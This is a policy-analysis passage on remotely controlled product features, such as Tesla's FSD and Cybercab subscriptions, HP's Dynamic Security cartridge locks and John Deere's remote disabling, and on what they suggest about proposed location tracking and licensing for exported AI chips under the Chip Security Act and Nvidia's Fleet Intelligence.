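Tesla reported 1.74 million FSD customers worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. About half were subscribers, and the others had bought it outright. Stumpf, in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, estimated the yearly income from 875,000 subscribers at $99 a month:

875,000 × $99 × 12 ≈ $1.04 billion

The estimate assumes that everyone pays the American price and that new subscribers replace those who leave. Tesla has not said how long subscribers stay. In North America, 75% of the cars it delivered that quarter included FSD, up from 55% the quarter before. New cars come with a free month of FSD, but Tesla excludes free trials from its total. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president for AI software, said buyers were signing up even though they had the free month.

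Most of this income probably depends on the lock, because few drivers would voluntarily pay Tesla $99 a month for something their cars did anyway. Tesla could recover some of the money by raising the price of its cars. Even so, the FSD revenue that depends on the lock could easily be hundreds of millions of dollars a year, enough to cover a lot of server costs and lost sales from irritated customers.

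Tesla has succeeded with FSD partly because its customers, unlike buyers of BMW's seat heaters, are paying for software that the maker keeps improving, as Nvidia's virtual GPU customers are. A driver may also use FSD on almost every trip. Stumpf notes that consumers generally reject car subscriptions, so Tesla's success is a poor guide to what another maker could charge for a heated steering wheel.

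### A car that needs a subscription to drive

Owners can drive other Teslas without FSD, but not the Cybercab, a two-seater that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to order one for $29,990, plus $299 a month. Its email to them included the words "Subscription required for operation", according to Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. Tesla planned to start deliveries in Austin in December.

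The contract also restricts where the car can go and who can have it. Owners may drive only in areas that Tesla has enabled, at first parts of Texas and Florida, and Tesla may change the boundaries. *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) reports that owners cannot sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. Anyone who does so without permission faces a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Owners generally cannot lend the car unless they ride along, and they need Tesla's authorization to use it for deliveries or as a taxi.

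These terms resemble the controls export officials want for AI chips: approved buyers, approved locations and no unauthorized resale. They also give Tesla the contractual power to disable a product's main function for a reason other than nonpayment. There has not yet been a private Cybercab resale for Tesla to penalize, so nobody knows how readily it would use this power or whether a court would allow it.

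The commercial terms may change. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) reported that Musk considered the $299 fee too high and suggested about $115. A lower fee would reduce Tesla's income per car but not its control over the car. Musk also expects Tesla to keep most Cybercabs and run them as taxis. Tesla would then control those cars as their owner and have less need for a software lock on customers.

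### More range during Hurricane Irma

In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, the owner of a Model S 60 asked Tesla to unlock the rest of his battery so that he could get away more easily. Tesla then unlocked cars with locked battery capacity across the state for free, which Korosec (2017) traces to this request in *Why Tesla Was Right to Extend Its Cars' Battery Life During Irma*.

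Electrek's *Tesla remotely extends range of vehicles for free in Florida* (2017) first reported on September 9, 2017, that Tesla had unlocked extra battery capacity in cars limited to 60 kilowatt-hours. Morris (2017), in *How Tesla Is Helping Florida Drivers Escape Hurricane Irma*, reported that the update also covered cars limited to 70 kilowatt-hours, and that all the updated cars could use 75. Autoblog estimated that this added 30 or 40 miles per charge. Tesla told customers they could use the extra capacity until September 16, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tesla extended the battery life of its cars to help Florida residents* (2017).

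Tesla had built the lock to sell cars with different ranges, but within days it could use the same lock to change the capacity of particular cars in one state and set an end date for the change. A regulator issuing temporary licenses would need much the same abilities. Tesla kept the lock after the emergency, and owners who wanted the extra range permanently still had to pay.

Still, giving drivers more range is easier than taking it away. No driver had a reason to block this update, and Tesla gained good publicity for very little lost income. The decision was also Tesla's alone, and until it acted, people fleeing the storm in software-limited cars could not use their full battery capacity.

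### The machinery stolen from Melitopol

A theft of farm machinery in Ukraine tested whether a control works against an unwilling user, though the evidence is thinner. On May 1, 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 machines worth almost $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol, and sent some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves couldn't use the machines that reached Chechnya because someone had locked them remotely. GPS signals placed the equipment in the village of Zakhan Yurt.

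The CNN story carried by CTV News relies on a Ukrainian businessman in the area, and DW noted that CNN did not name him. Later articles repeated CNN's story, so they add little independent support. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, and The Washington Times (2022) both credited Agrotek with disabling the machines.

If the dealer did it, the manufacturer in the United States was not the only company that could stop a John Deere machine. A local dealer could act faster in a conflict, because it can see what has happened and has its own reasons to act. But more people could then misuse the control or let an intruder use it. The equivalent for AI chips would be letting a reseller in Malaysia disable the servers it had sold, which would be risky if the reseller worked with smugglers.

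The reported events almost give the persistence argument's last premise the direct support it needs. Someone apparently used a control in a commercial product to disable its main function, for a reason unrelated to an unpaid bill. But the control seems to have been closer to an anti-theft system than to a paid feature lock, and it stopped thieves rather than customers. A company might readily disable stolen stock and still resist a government order to disable equipment a customer had bought legally.

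The thieves also seem to have left the machines able to send their positions and receive commands. A chip smuggler could block both by keeping stolen servers offline, so governance designs rely on licenses that must be renewed.

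## Printers: cartridges that must prove who made them

The cartridge lock on HP printers is the closest commercial parallel to an AI chip whose rules can change after sale. For ten years HP, one of the world's largest printer makers, has used firmware updates to change which cartridges its printers accept after people have bought them. A cartridge that worked one day may stop working the next. HP does this to ordinary customers and has continued despite lawsuits and fines.

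### How a printer checks a cartridge

Printer makers often sell the printer cheaply and earn their profit on ink and toner, the powder that laser printers use. Rival companies sell cheaper cartridges for the same printers. To keep them out, a maker can put a small chip on each of its own cartridges and have the printer test it:

1. The owner inserts a cartridge. Its chip holds a serial number and a secret key that the maker wrote there at the factory.
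2. The printer reads the serial number and sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
3. The chip combines the challenge with its key and returns the result.
4. The printer, which can work out the same key, does the same calculation. If the two results match, it prints. Otherwise it shows an error message and refuses.

The reply in the third step has this form:

reply = MAC(key, challenge ‖ serial number)

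MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. The challenge is new each time, so a recorded reply is useless, as with KeyVisor's nonce.

HP doesn't publish the details of its test, but a lawsuit over Lexmark's printers put a similar design on the public record. The printer and the chip on its cartridge each calculated a code, and the printer worked only if the codes matched.

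HP printers check a cartridge's chip, not its ink. They accept refilled cartridges that still have their original HP chip but block cartridges with another company's chip.

*Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) describes printers that refuse compatible cartridges as the simplest and probably most common case of "software doping", in which a maker hides a function that serves someone other than the owner or society. As a test for honest software, the paper suggests that a printer given the same document should behave the same way with every standard cartridge. The maker may add extras for its own brand, such as a new file format that needs a new kind of cartridge, as long as ordinary documents print with every standard cartridge.

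The difficulty is that someone has to decide which cartridges are standard. HP says its printers are intended only for cartridges with HP chips, and by that definition the printers would pass.

### How an update can turn a good cartridge into a bad one

HP calls its version of the lock Dynamic Security. HP's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), from a lawsuit over laser printers, defines it as technology that runs authentication checks "that change over time". A simple lock of this kind could be built by giving every genuine chip three secret keys and having the printer use only the first. A rival who extracts that key can make chips that pass, until the printer maker sends out firmware that uses the second key. Genuine chips already contain that key, so they still work, but every rival chip fails, including those in shops and customers' cupboards. The rival then has to extract the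 second key and make new chips, and the printer maker can later switch to the third.

The effect on owners is similar whichever method HP uses. HP warns in a notice that cartridges with non-HP chips "may function for a period of time, but then cease to function".

Owners' one defense is to refuse updates. Most HP printers can either install updates automatically or ask first, and a printer that never gets the new firmware keeps using the old test. But refusing updates can also leave security flaws unfixed. Petrie and colleagues' governance design for AI chips would stop owners from avoiding updates this way by having each recurring license state the oldest rules a chip may run. HP does something similar commercially by requiring customers who join Instant Ink, its ink subscription, to let their printers update automatically.

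### Ten years of Dynamic Security

On September 13, 2016, many owners of HP's OfficeJet printers found that cartridges from other companies had stopped working. The Dutch ink seller 123inkt received many complaints and concluded that HP had programmed the date into firmware already in the printers. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which sued HP on behalf of customers, says the error message falsely described the cartridges as damaged or missing.

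In HP's *Dedicated to the best printing experience* (September 28, 2016), chief operating officer Jon Flaxman apologized for how HP had communicated, but not for the lock itself. He said HP would keep using methods that might block other companies' supplies. HP also offered optional firmware, available by October 12, that removed Dynamic Security from the affected printers. Owners had done nothing to get the lock, but to remove it they had to find their model on HP's support site and install the firmware themselves. Anyone who missed the announcement probably kept the lock.

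Girard Sharp's *Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2019), filed in a federal court in California, describes the settlement of the customers' lawsuit. HP paid $1.5 million and agreed not to bring Dynamic Security back on the printers the case covered, but it could still use the lock on other models. BornCity's *Firmware Update blocks again non HP Printer Cartridges* had already described a new OfficeJet update dated September 13, 2017, exactly a year after the first rejections.

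Later disputes cost HP money but did less to the lock.

| Dispute | What HP paid or agreed to pay | Effect on the lock |
|---|---|---|
| US owners of inkjet printers, 2016–2019 | $1.5 million | HP may not restore it on the printers covered |
| Italian competition authority, 2020 | €10 million | HP kept it |
| European consumer groups, 2022 | Up to $1.35 million | HP kept it |
| US owners of laser printers, 2020–2025 | $740,000, mostly lawyers' fees | HP kept it, with warnings |
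| US antitrust suit, 2024–2026 | Nothing so far | HP kept it |

The Italian authority objected that HP had not clearly told buyers its printers would reject some cartridges. HP's firmware also recorded which cartridges people used, and the authority found that HP used these records to plan its sales strategy and to refuse warranty repairs. The lock therefore also gave HP information about its customers, as attestation could for a chipmaker. Australia also dealt with the lock through disclosure. According to ChannelNews' *HP Blocks Third-Party Printer Ink With Firmware Update*, HP had to state on packaging and at the point of sale that the feature is meant to stop people using non-HP cartridges.

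The American suit over laser printers began in December 2020. The customers claimed that HP's updates "act as malware", as PC Gamer reported. In December 2023 the judge refused to let them seek damages as a group, but let them keep seeking changes to HP's conduct. The ruling weakened their position, and the parties agreed to settle in August 2024. TechSpot reported that each of the three named plaintiffs would get $5,000 and that HP would pay $725,000 in legal fees and expenses, while other affected customers would get nothing. Those customers may still sue for money individually, but few would do so over the price of a toner cartridge.

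TechSpot also reported that owners of certain LaserJet models could now decline Dynamic Security updates, and RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement* said the plaintiffs saw this as a win. But the agreement only requires HP to "continue to" offer the choice on 21 models, so HP was already offering it. The requirement lasts one year for 17 of the models and four years for the other four. The judge approved the deal in March 2025, so the one-year promises have probably expired. HP could also drop its promises early if it changed Dynamic Security in a way that made the agreed warnings inaccurate.

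The antitrust suit challenged the lock itself. In *Class Action Complaint* (2024), Renee Robinson and ten other customers sued HP in Illinois. Bradley's *HP Facing Antitrust Class Action Alleging Unlawful Self-Preferencing* (2024) summarizes their allegation that HP used firmware updates to disable printers containing rival cartridges while raising its own ink prices.

Judge Martha Pacold dismissed the suit on September 30, 2025. She found that the customers had not made out a claim under the federal law against monopolization (Bloomberg Law, *HP Gets Consumer Print Cartridge Monopoly Lawsuit Tossed for Now*, 2025). She also rejected the claim that HP had unlawfully tied its ink to its printers. She let the customers amend their complaint (JD Journal, *HP Scores Legal Win as Judge Dismisses Consumer Lawsuit Over Third-Party Ink*, 2025), and they did. HP called their changes "few" in its motion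 against the amended complaint (Law360, *Robinson et al v. HP Inc*). The judge dismissed that complaint too (Vasant, *HP wins dismissal of amended US antitrust claims over printer ink cartridges*, 2026).

HP's stated policy is still to block non-HP chips and to warn that future updates may stop "cartridges that work today". Using another company's cartridge doesn't void the printer's warranty, but HP won't pay for damage the cartridge causes. Rossmann Group's *HP Dynamic Security*, a page on a consumer-rights wiki, describes a related feature called Cartridge Protection, which ties a cartridge permanently to the first printer that uses it. Dynamic Security allows the chip from an empty HP cartridge to be reused in a rival's new one, but Cartridge Protection prevents this.

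### Cartridges that HP can switch off

Instant Ink customers pay HP each month for a set number of printed pages. HP mails them cartridges, which it still owns, and the printer reports its page count over the internet. When a customer cancels, the cartridges work until the end of the billing period. HP then disables them remotely, even if they are full of ink. The customer has to buy an ordinary cartridge to keep printing.

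This arrangement has all three parts of offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe. The subscription is the license, the page count is the meter, and the disabled cartridge is the throttle. It also shows that consumers will accept a recurring license for a machine's main function if the price is right. On a late-2025 earnings call covered by AlphaStreet, HP said its consumer printing subscriptions brought in just under $1 billion a year and were growing at a double-digit rate. That was about 6% of its printing revenue.

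Instant Ink would have two weaknesses as a means of government control. HP disables the cartridge, not the printer, so anyone who can get a different cartridge can keep printing. Unlike offline licensing, the service also needs an internet connection to count pages.

### How much income depends on the lock

HP's printing business had revenue of $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 31, 2026, down 1% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). Personal computers brought in $11.8 billion. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026) gives operating margins of 19.7% for printing and 3.0% for computers, so printing made an operating profit of roughly $850 million and computers about $350 million.

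HP's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2025, the latest full-year breakdown, shows that supplies, chiefly ink and toner, accounted for $10.9 billion of the $16.7 billion in printing revenue, or 65%. Printing as a whole produced 30% of the company's revenue but 62% of the earnings of its business segments.

The revenue that depends on the lock must be far below HP's $10.9 billion in supplies revenue. Many customers would buy HP's cartridges anyway because they trust the brand, have a supply contract or don't want to think about ink. The $10.9 billion also includes supplies for industrial printing, where customers may have different reasons to stay with HP. And the lock can't make people print more. Supplies revenue fell by almost 5% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, even though Dynamic Security was in place throughout.

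Even so, the lock doesn't need to save many sales to be worth keeping. One percent of HP's supplies revenue is $109 million a year. The payments in the table above total about $16 million over a decade, a little more than half a day's supplies revenue. HP also pays lawyers and the engineers who maintain the lock, and it loses some printer sales to annoyed customers. Outsiders can't measure those lost sales, but they are probably smaller than Intel's risk of losing server buyers to AMD, because other printer makers also restrict cartridges. A customer who leaves HP because of its chips may find similar ones in Canon's or Epson's cartridges. The main alternative is a printer with a refillable tank, which usually costs more to buy.

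The best evidence that HP values the lock is what it tells investors. In its *Form 10-K* (2025), HP warns that regulation or legal challenges might leave it unable to stop imitation supplies "using technological protection measures", so it treats losing the lock as a business risk. HP has also kept the lock through ten years of complaints. Printers therefore support the persistence argument's third premise, that the income from a lock can outweigh its costs, more strongly than Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses do.

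### The security argument

HP's justification for the lock has several parts. It says that Dynamic Security protects print quality, the integrity of its printers and its intellectual property, and an older HP support page adds counterfeiting and warranty fraud. In January 2024 Enrique Lores, then HP's chief executive, emphasized a more alarming reason. He told the television channel CNBC that HP had seen viruses embedded in cartridges, which could pass to the printer and from there to a network. (He left in February 2026 to run PayPal, according to Alspach (2026), in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*.)

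Some research supports him. HP pays outside researchers to find flaws in its products, and in 2022 it publicized an attack that one of them had found. The researcher used a reprogrammable cartridge chip to send the printer more data than it had reserved space for. The extra data overwrote other parts of the printer's memory, which let the researcher run code on the printer. HP argued that its own chips were safer because nobody could reprogram them after manufacture. It knew of no criminal who had used the method.

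RTM World noted that experts played down the danger of hacking through cartridges. An attacker would have to get a doctored cartridge into the right printer, and most office networks have easier ways in. The flaw was in the printer's code for reading messages from the cartridge chip. If HP corrected that code, an oversized message would do no harm, whoever had made the chip.

Authentication also cannot keep a hostile chip from communicating with the printer, since the printer must exchange messages with a chip to test it. The chip could attack during that exchange, before it failed the test. HP could fairly answer that a small, well-checked exchange exposes less of the printer's software than full communication would. That is a reason to authenticate chips, but a weak reason to let only one company supply them. HP could, for example, publish a security standard and sign rivals' chips that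 met it.

HP was using the lock commercially before it publicized this research. Its September 2016 statement mentioned "potential security risks", but it came two weeks after the rejections and described no attack. The cartridge attack became public six years later. HP's behavior also fits poorly with a serious fear of infected cartridges. In 2016 it offered customers firmware that removed the protection, and it still lets most owners refuse updates that strengthen it. Lores gave a commercial reason in the same interview, saying that a customer who doesn't use HP's supplies is a bad investment for the company.

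HP's security reason may be sincere. A lock can protect both a network and a profit margin, and a company has little reason to find out how much it does of each. Security and profit would overlap more for chipmakers, because signed firmware protects AI chips against attackers who want to steal valuable models, a much more plausible threat than an ink cartridge carrying malware. If a government withdrew a licensing rule, a chipmaker could keep the licensing mechanism for security reasons that were partly true, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the real reason was money.

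### Why the right to refill doesn't open the lock

American courts have twice ruled against Lexmark's attempts to use intellectual property law to control its cartridges, but neither ruling required the company to remove a lock.

*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) arose from toner cartridges that Lexmark sold at a discount to customers who agreed to return the empties only to Lexmark. A chip on each cartridge enforced the deal. Static Control, a supplier to companies that refill cartridges, made a chip that passed Lexmark's authentication test. Lexmark sued under copyright law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, whose *anti-circumvention rule* forbids selling tools that bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Lexmark argued that the printer's firmware was such a work and that the authentication test controlled access to it.

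A lower court agreed and ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit overturned the order. It reasoned that the test stopped people from using the firmware but did not control access to it, because anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read the firmware straight from its memory without passing the test. The court compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front.

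By the same comparison, a maker that encrypts its firmware has locked the front door too, and would have a stronger case under the anti-circumvention rule. One of the judges, Gilbert Merritt, anticipated this and wrote separately that companies should not be able to gain control of replacement parts just by changing such details. But his opinion doesn't bind other courts, so the owner of an AI chip with encrypted firmware couldn't rely on *Static Control* for protection after breaking a feature lock or buying a tool to do it.

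Lexmark was still selling discounted cartridges on condition that customers neither reuse nor resell them. Other companies collected the empties, defeated the chips, refilled the cartridges and sold them. Lexmark sued one of them, Impression Products, for patent infringement. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled for Impression under the doctrine of *patent exhaustion*, under which a patent holder that sells an item can no longer use its patents to control what happens to it. This holds even if the buyer promised not to resell the item, and even if the first sale took place abroad. Lexmark could still sue a customer for breaking the promise, but only under contract law, and it had no contract claim against a refiller that never signed the contract.

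A buyer can therefore be legally free to refill a cartridge but unable to print with it. Patent exhaustion takes away the maker's power to sue over the item, but it doesn't require the maker's printer to accept the refilled cartridge. The Supreme Court mentioned Lexmark's chips only as background and had no reason to rule on them. *Static Control* let a rival sell a chip that passed the printer's test, but Lexmark could still change the test, as HP does through its firmware updates. When a court ruling stops a company from suing its competitors, firmware may block them more cheaply than lawsuits would, because the company doesn't have to find each refiller or prove anything to a judge.

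Patent exhaustion also depends on a sale. HP keeps ownership of its Instant Ink cartridges, so customers who refill one can't argue that a sale ended HP's patent rights in it. A chipmaker that wanted to keep as much legal control as possible could likewise rent out its chips. If it sold them, it could not use its patents to stop a resale, but it could design the firmware not to work for the next owner.

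### New rules in Europe and the United States

European law has begun to address locks like HP's directly, mainly by requiring honesty about them. A 2024 EU directive on consumers and the green transition, which took effect on September 27, 2026, adds several practices to the EU's list of those that are always unfair. A trader may not hide that a product will work less well with another company's consumables, or falsely claim that it will. It also may not hide that a software update will make a product work worse, or push customers to replace consumables before they need to. The directive's introduction gives printers and ink cartridges as an example. HP can comply by printing a clear warning, much as it already has to in Australia.

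The EU's right-to-repair directive, which member countries had to apply from July 31, 2026, limits the technology itself by forbidding manufacturers from using hardware or software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. However, it covers only listed products, such as washing machines and phones, and the list adopted in 2024 doesn't include printers. Protecting intellectual property also counts as a legitimate reason, and HP already says that is one purpose of Dynamic Security.

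In the United States, Oregon and Colorado have restricted *parts pairing*, in which software stops a device from accepting a replacement part that the maker hasn't approved. Oregon's law took effect in 2025 and Colorado's ban in 2026. Lawmakers in both states were thinking mainly of repairs to devices like phones. It is unclear whether an ink cartridge counts as a part, since people replace it when it is empty, not broken.

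These laws would do little to help the owner of a locked AI chip. The European directives protect consumers, but companies that buy data-center chips have to negotiate their own protection in the sales contract.

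## AI chip controls in 2025 and 2026: what chipmakers gain and lose

HP, IBM and Tesla designed their locks to suit themselves, but members of Congress want to require AI chipmakers to add a control they did not ask for. No such law has passed, but chipmakers have had to respond to the proposals since 2025. Their responses give some idea of what they think they would lose by adding the control and what they might want in return.

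### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is meant to expose smuggling by checking where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on May 15. It would require companies such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

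Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He originally wanted a stronger law than the Act, which covers only location checks. In May 2025 Reuters described his plan for a bill that would also stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. That would have let the government throttle chips, as offline licensing would.

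The bill has become looser since then. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal background, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law took effect, rather than the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits would count. Rehman objects that a smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence.

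Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to comply: inspecting facilities, having companies vouch for their chips' locations, or having the chips answer location signals, called pings. The argument that chipmakers would keep the controls because they make money applies only to pings. If Congress repealed the law, a chipmaker that had relied on inspectors could stop sending them, and its chips would contain nothing it could later charge for. A chipmaker that had used pings would still have working software and a network of servers.

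*The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page named after the bill it supports, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which shut a chip down remotely. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a mechanism that would "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area.) The clause limits what the government could demand under the Act, but it would not stop a chipmaker from voluntarily adding a kill switch or a paid feature lock.

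Supporters have tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding. On November 18, Rehman wrote that it was still under negotiation, with the final text due in December.

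Foster has returned to his first idea. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect.

### How a ping shows where a chip is

Suppose a data center in Kuala Lumpur buys a chip, and the chipmaker or someone it trusts runs a "landmark" server nearby. The server sends the chip a random challenge, as a printer does to a cartridge, and the chip signs it with its secret key to prove its identity. The server times the exchange. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 600 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 300 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur,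 would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, unless someone has extracted its key and put it in another device. A slow reply is harder to interpret because a busy network could delay the reply of a chip that is in the right place. According to the campaign page, the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles. GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data center's walls.

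Most of the parts for a location check already exist. The chip needs a key and a way to sign messages, and modern Nvidia GPUs have both for attestation. James Petrie, who designed the offline licensing scheme, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the key is in the processors. Researchers have demonstrated the check on H100 chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. It estimated that the network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The demonstration ran on Google's cloud servers, so using existing data centers might cost less.

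A chip that only responds to pings needs no license, meter or throttle. If it ends up in the wrong country, it keeps working at full speed, and someone has to act on the report.

### Nvidia's promise of no kill switches

Soon after lawmakers introduced the bill in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Transformer wrote that the tracking proposal had probably added to their concerns. In response, Nvidia said publicly that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and that putting either in a GPU was a bad idea. The campaign page quotes Nvidia's slogan as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

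The statement rejected more than the Chip Security Act asked for. A location ping can't shut down a chip or reveal what it is computing. But a foreign buyer who worries that Washington can reach into a chip may not be reassured that, for now, the chip only reports where it is. According to Transformer, Nvidia regarded backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, a loss of trust among customers overseas.

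The campaign page also quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." Under that definition, Nvidia could offer a tracking tool without breaking its promise, as long as customers decided whether to use it.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets a company monitor its GPUs across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country the GPUs were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software is free and open source, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). In a May 2026 blog post, Nvidia listed three uses: seeing where a fleet's GPUs are, monitoring their health, and checking cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them.

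All three involve reporting on a GPU, and none would let Nvidia turn one off. Customers can see the reports and use them to prove what chips they have, and where, to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Nvidia calls Fleet Intelligence a "managed service", which suggests the company runs part of it and can see at least some of the data. Nvidia has not described any live feed to the government.

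EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's tool estimates a GPU's location partly from communication delays, as a ping-based check does. Nvidia had therefore built something close to the strictest option in the Chip Security Act while the bill was still in Congress, and presented the tool as a convenience for data-center managers.

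### What the industry said in public and in private

Chipmakers mostly left public opposition to their trade groups. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of whether they would work. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill outright, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

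Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on November 12, 2026, that the company's representatives had privately said they could do what the bill required. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but when the technical details came up, the reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this."

There are good reasons to believe Foster, even though he sponsors the bill and has an interest in it looking easy. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm what he said, but the campaign page quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop". By the time of the interview, Nvidia had also been offering Fleet Intelligence for nearly a year.

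The association's objection could still have been sincere. It speaks for many companies, and some of them may lack the attestation features that Nvidia already has. Checking a few H100s in a demonstration is also easier than checking every exported chip, including those in data centers with no internet connection. The trade groups wanted someone to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before it became compulsory. The bill's supporters called this demand a Catch-22, because nobody can validate the technology at that scale without deploying it widely. They also pointed out that offline data centers could use audits or a certificate from an American company instead.

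Foster said he had not asked Nvidia why it didn't adopt such controls voluntarily. One plausible reason is competition. If Nvidia acted alone, nervous foreign buyers would have a reason to choose AMD, whereas a law would apply to both companies. Nvidia could therefore be unwilling to go first but able to tolerate a mandate. The industry still fought the mandate, probably because a law would not bind Chinese makers such as Huawei, so the American companies could all lose sales.

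### Nvidia makes tracking compulsory

Nvidia changed its position within three weeks of Foster's interview. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about as many as one leading AI developer might use for training. It would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

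*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described Nvidia's export compliance overhaul as a shift from its earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia did not say what it would do if a neocloud refused to comply. It could presumably stop selling chips to that neocloud, which would matter a great deal because neoclouds have to keep buying new ones.

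Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, over smuggling to China, and members of the House were due to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day after the announcement.

In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he told its chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

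In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a use Nvidia would not discuss a year earlier. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia must follow the policy the government sets. He took no position on the Chip Security Act or on kill switches.

According to the persistence argument, a control built for the government will turn into a product. Fleet Intelligence has moved the other way, from an optional tool for managing GPUs to a compulsory one for enforcing export rules. Nvidia may have intended both purposes from the start, since it announced the tool seven months after the bill. Either way, the case supports the premise that the same components can serve both governance and sales. It also weakens Nvidia's distinction between a backdoor and a feature "controlled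 by the user", because a neocloud that must run the software to get chips has little control over it.

### How a visible control can cost sales

China's questions to Nvidia show that a proposed control can quickly become a sales problem. Nvidia had to reassure buyers even though Congress had not passed the bill and the company had not yet announced Fleet Intelligence. Critics of the bill argue that tracking could defeat the administration's aim of having the world rely on American AI hardware. If foreign governments distrust tracked chips, some will turn to Huawei, although when Transformer examined the question, Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's in quality and it could make far fewer of them.

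Opponents also cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave American law enforcement a built-in way to read users' messages. Security experts warned that criminals could exploit it too, and the government abandoned the project after a public backlash. According to the campaign page, a ping differs because it needs no new hardware and can't read anyone's data. This answers the technical comparison well but does less to reassure buyers who object to American oversight itself.

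Nvidia could also lose sales of chips that end up with smugglers. The campaign page cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Someone had first bought those chips legally, so their makers had been paid. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, said companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". But stopping a smuggler costs Nvidia money only if no one else wants the chips, because when customers are waiting for deliveries, Nvidia can sell the chips to one of them.

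Distrust could lose a chipmaker more sales after a law requiring tracking ends. While the law is in force, a salesperson can tell a customer in Brazil or Indonesia that every American maker has to track its chips. Once the law is gone, keeping the tracking is the company's own decision, and a competitor can advertise chips without it. This is a reason to expect a maker to remove at least the parts of a remote control system that buyers notice and dislike.

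### How tracking can win access to restricted markets

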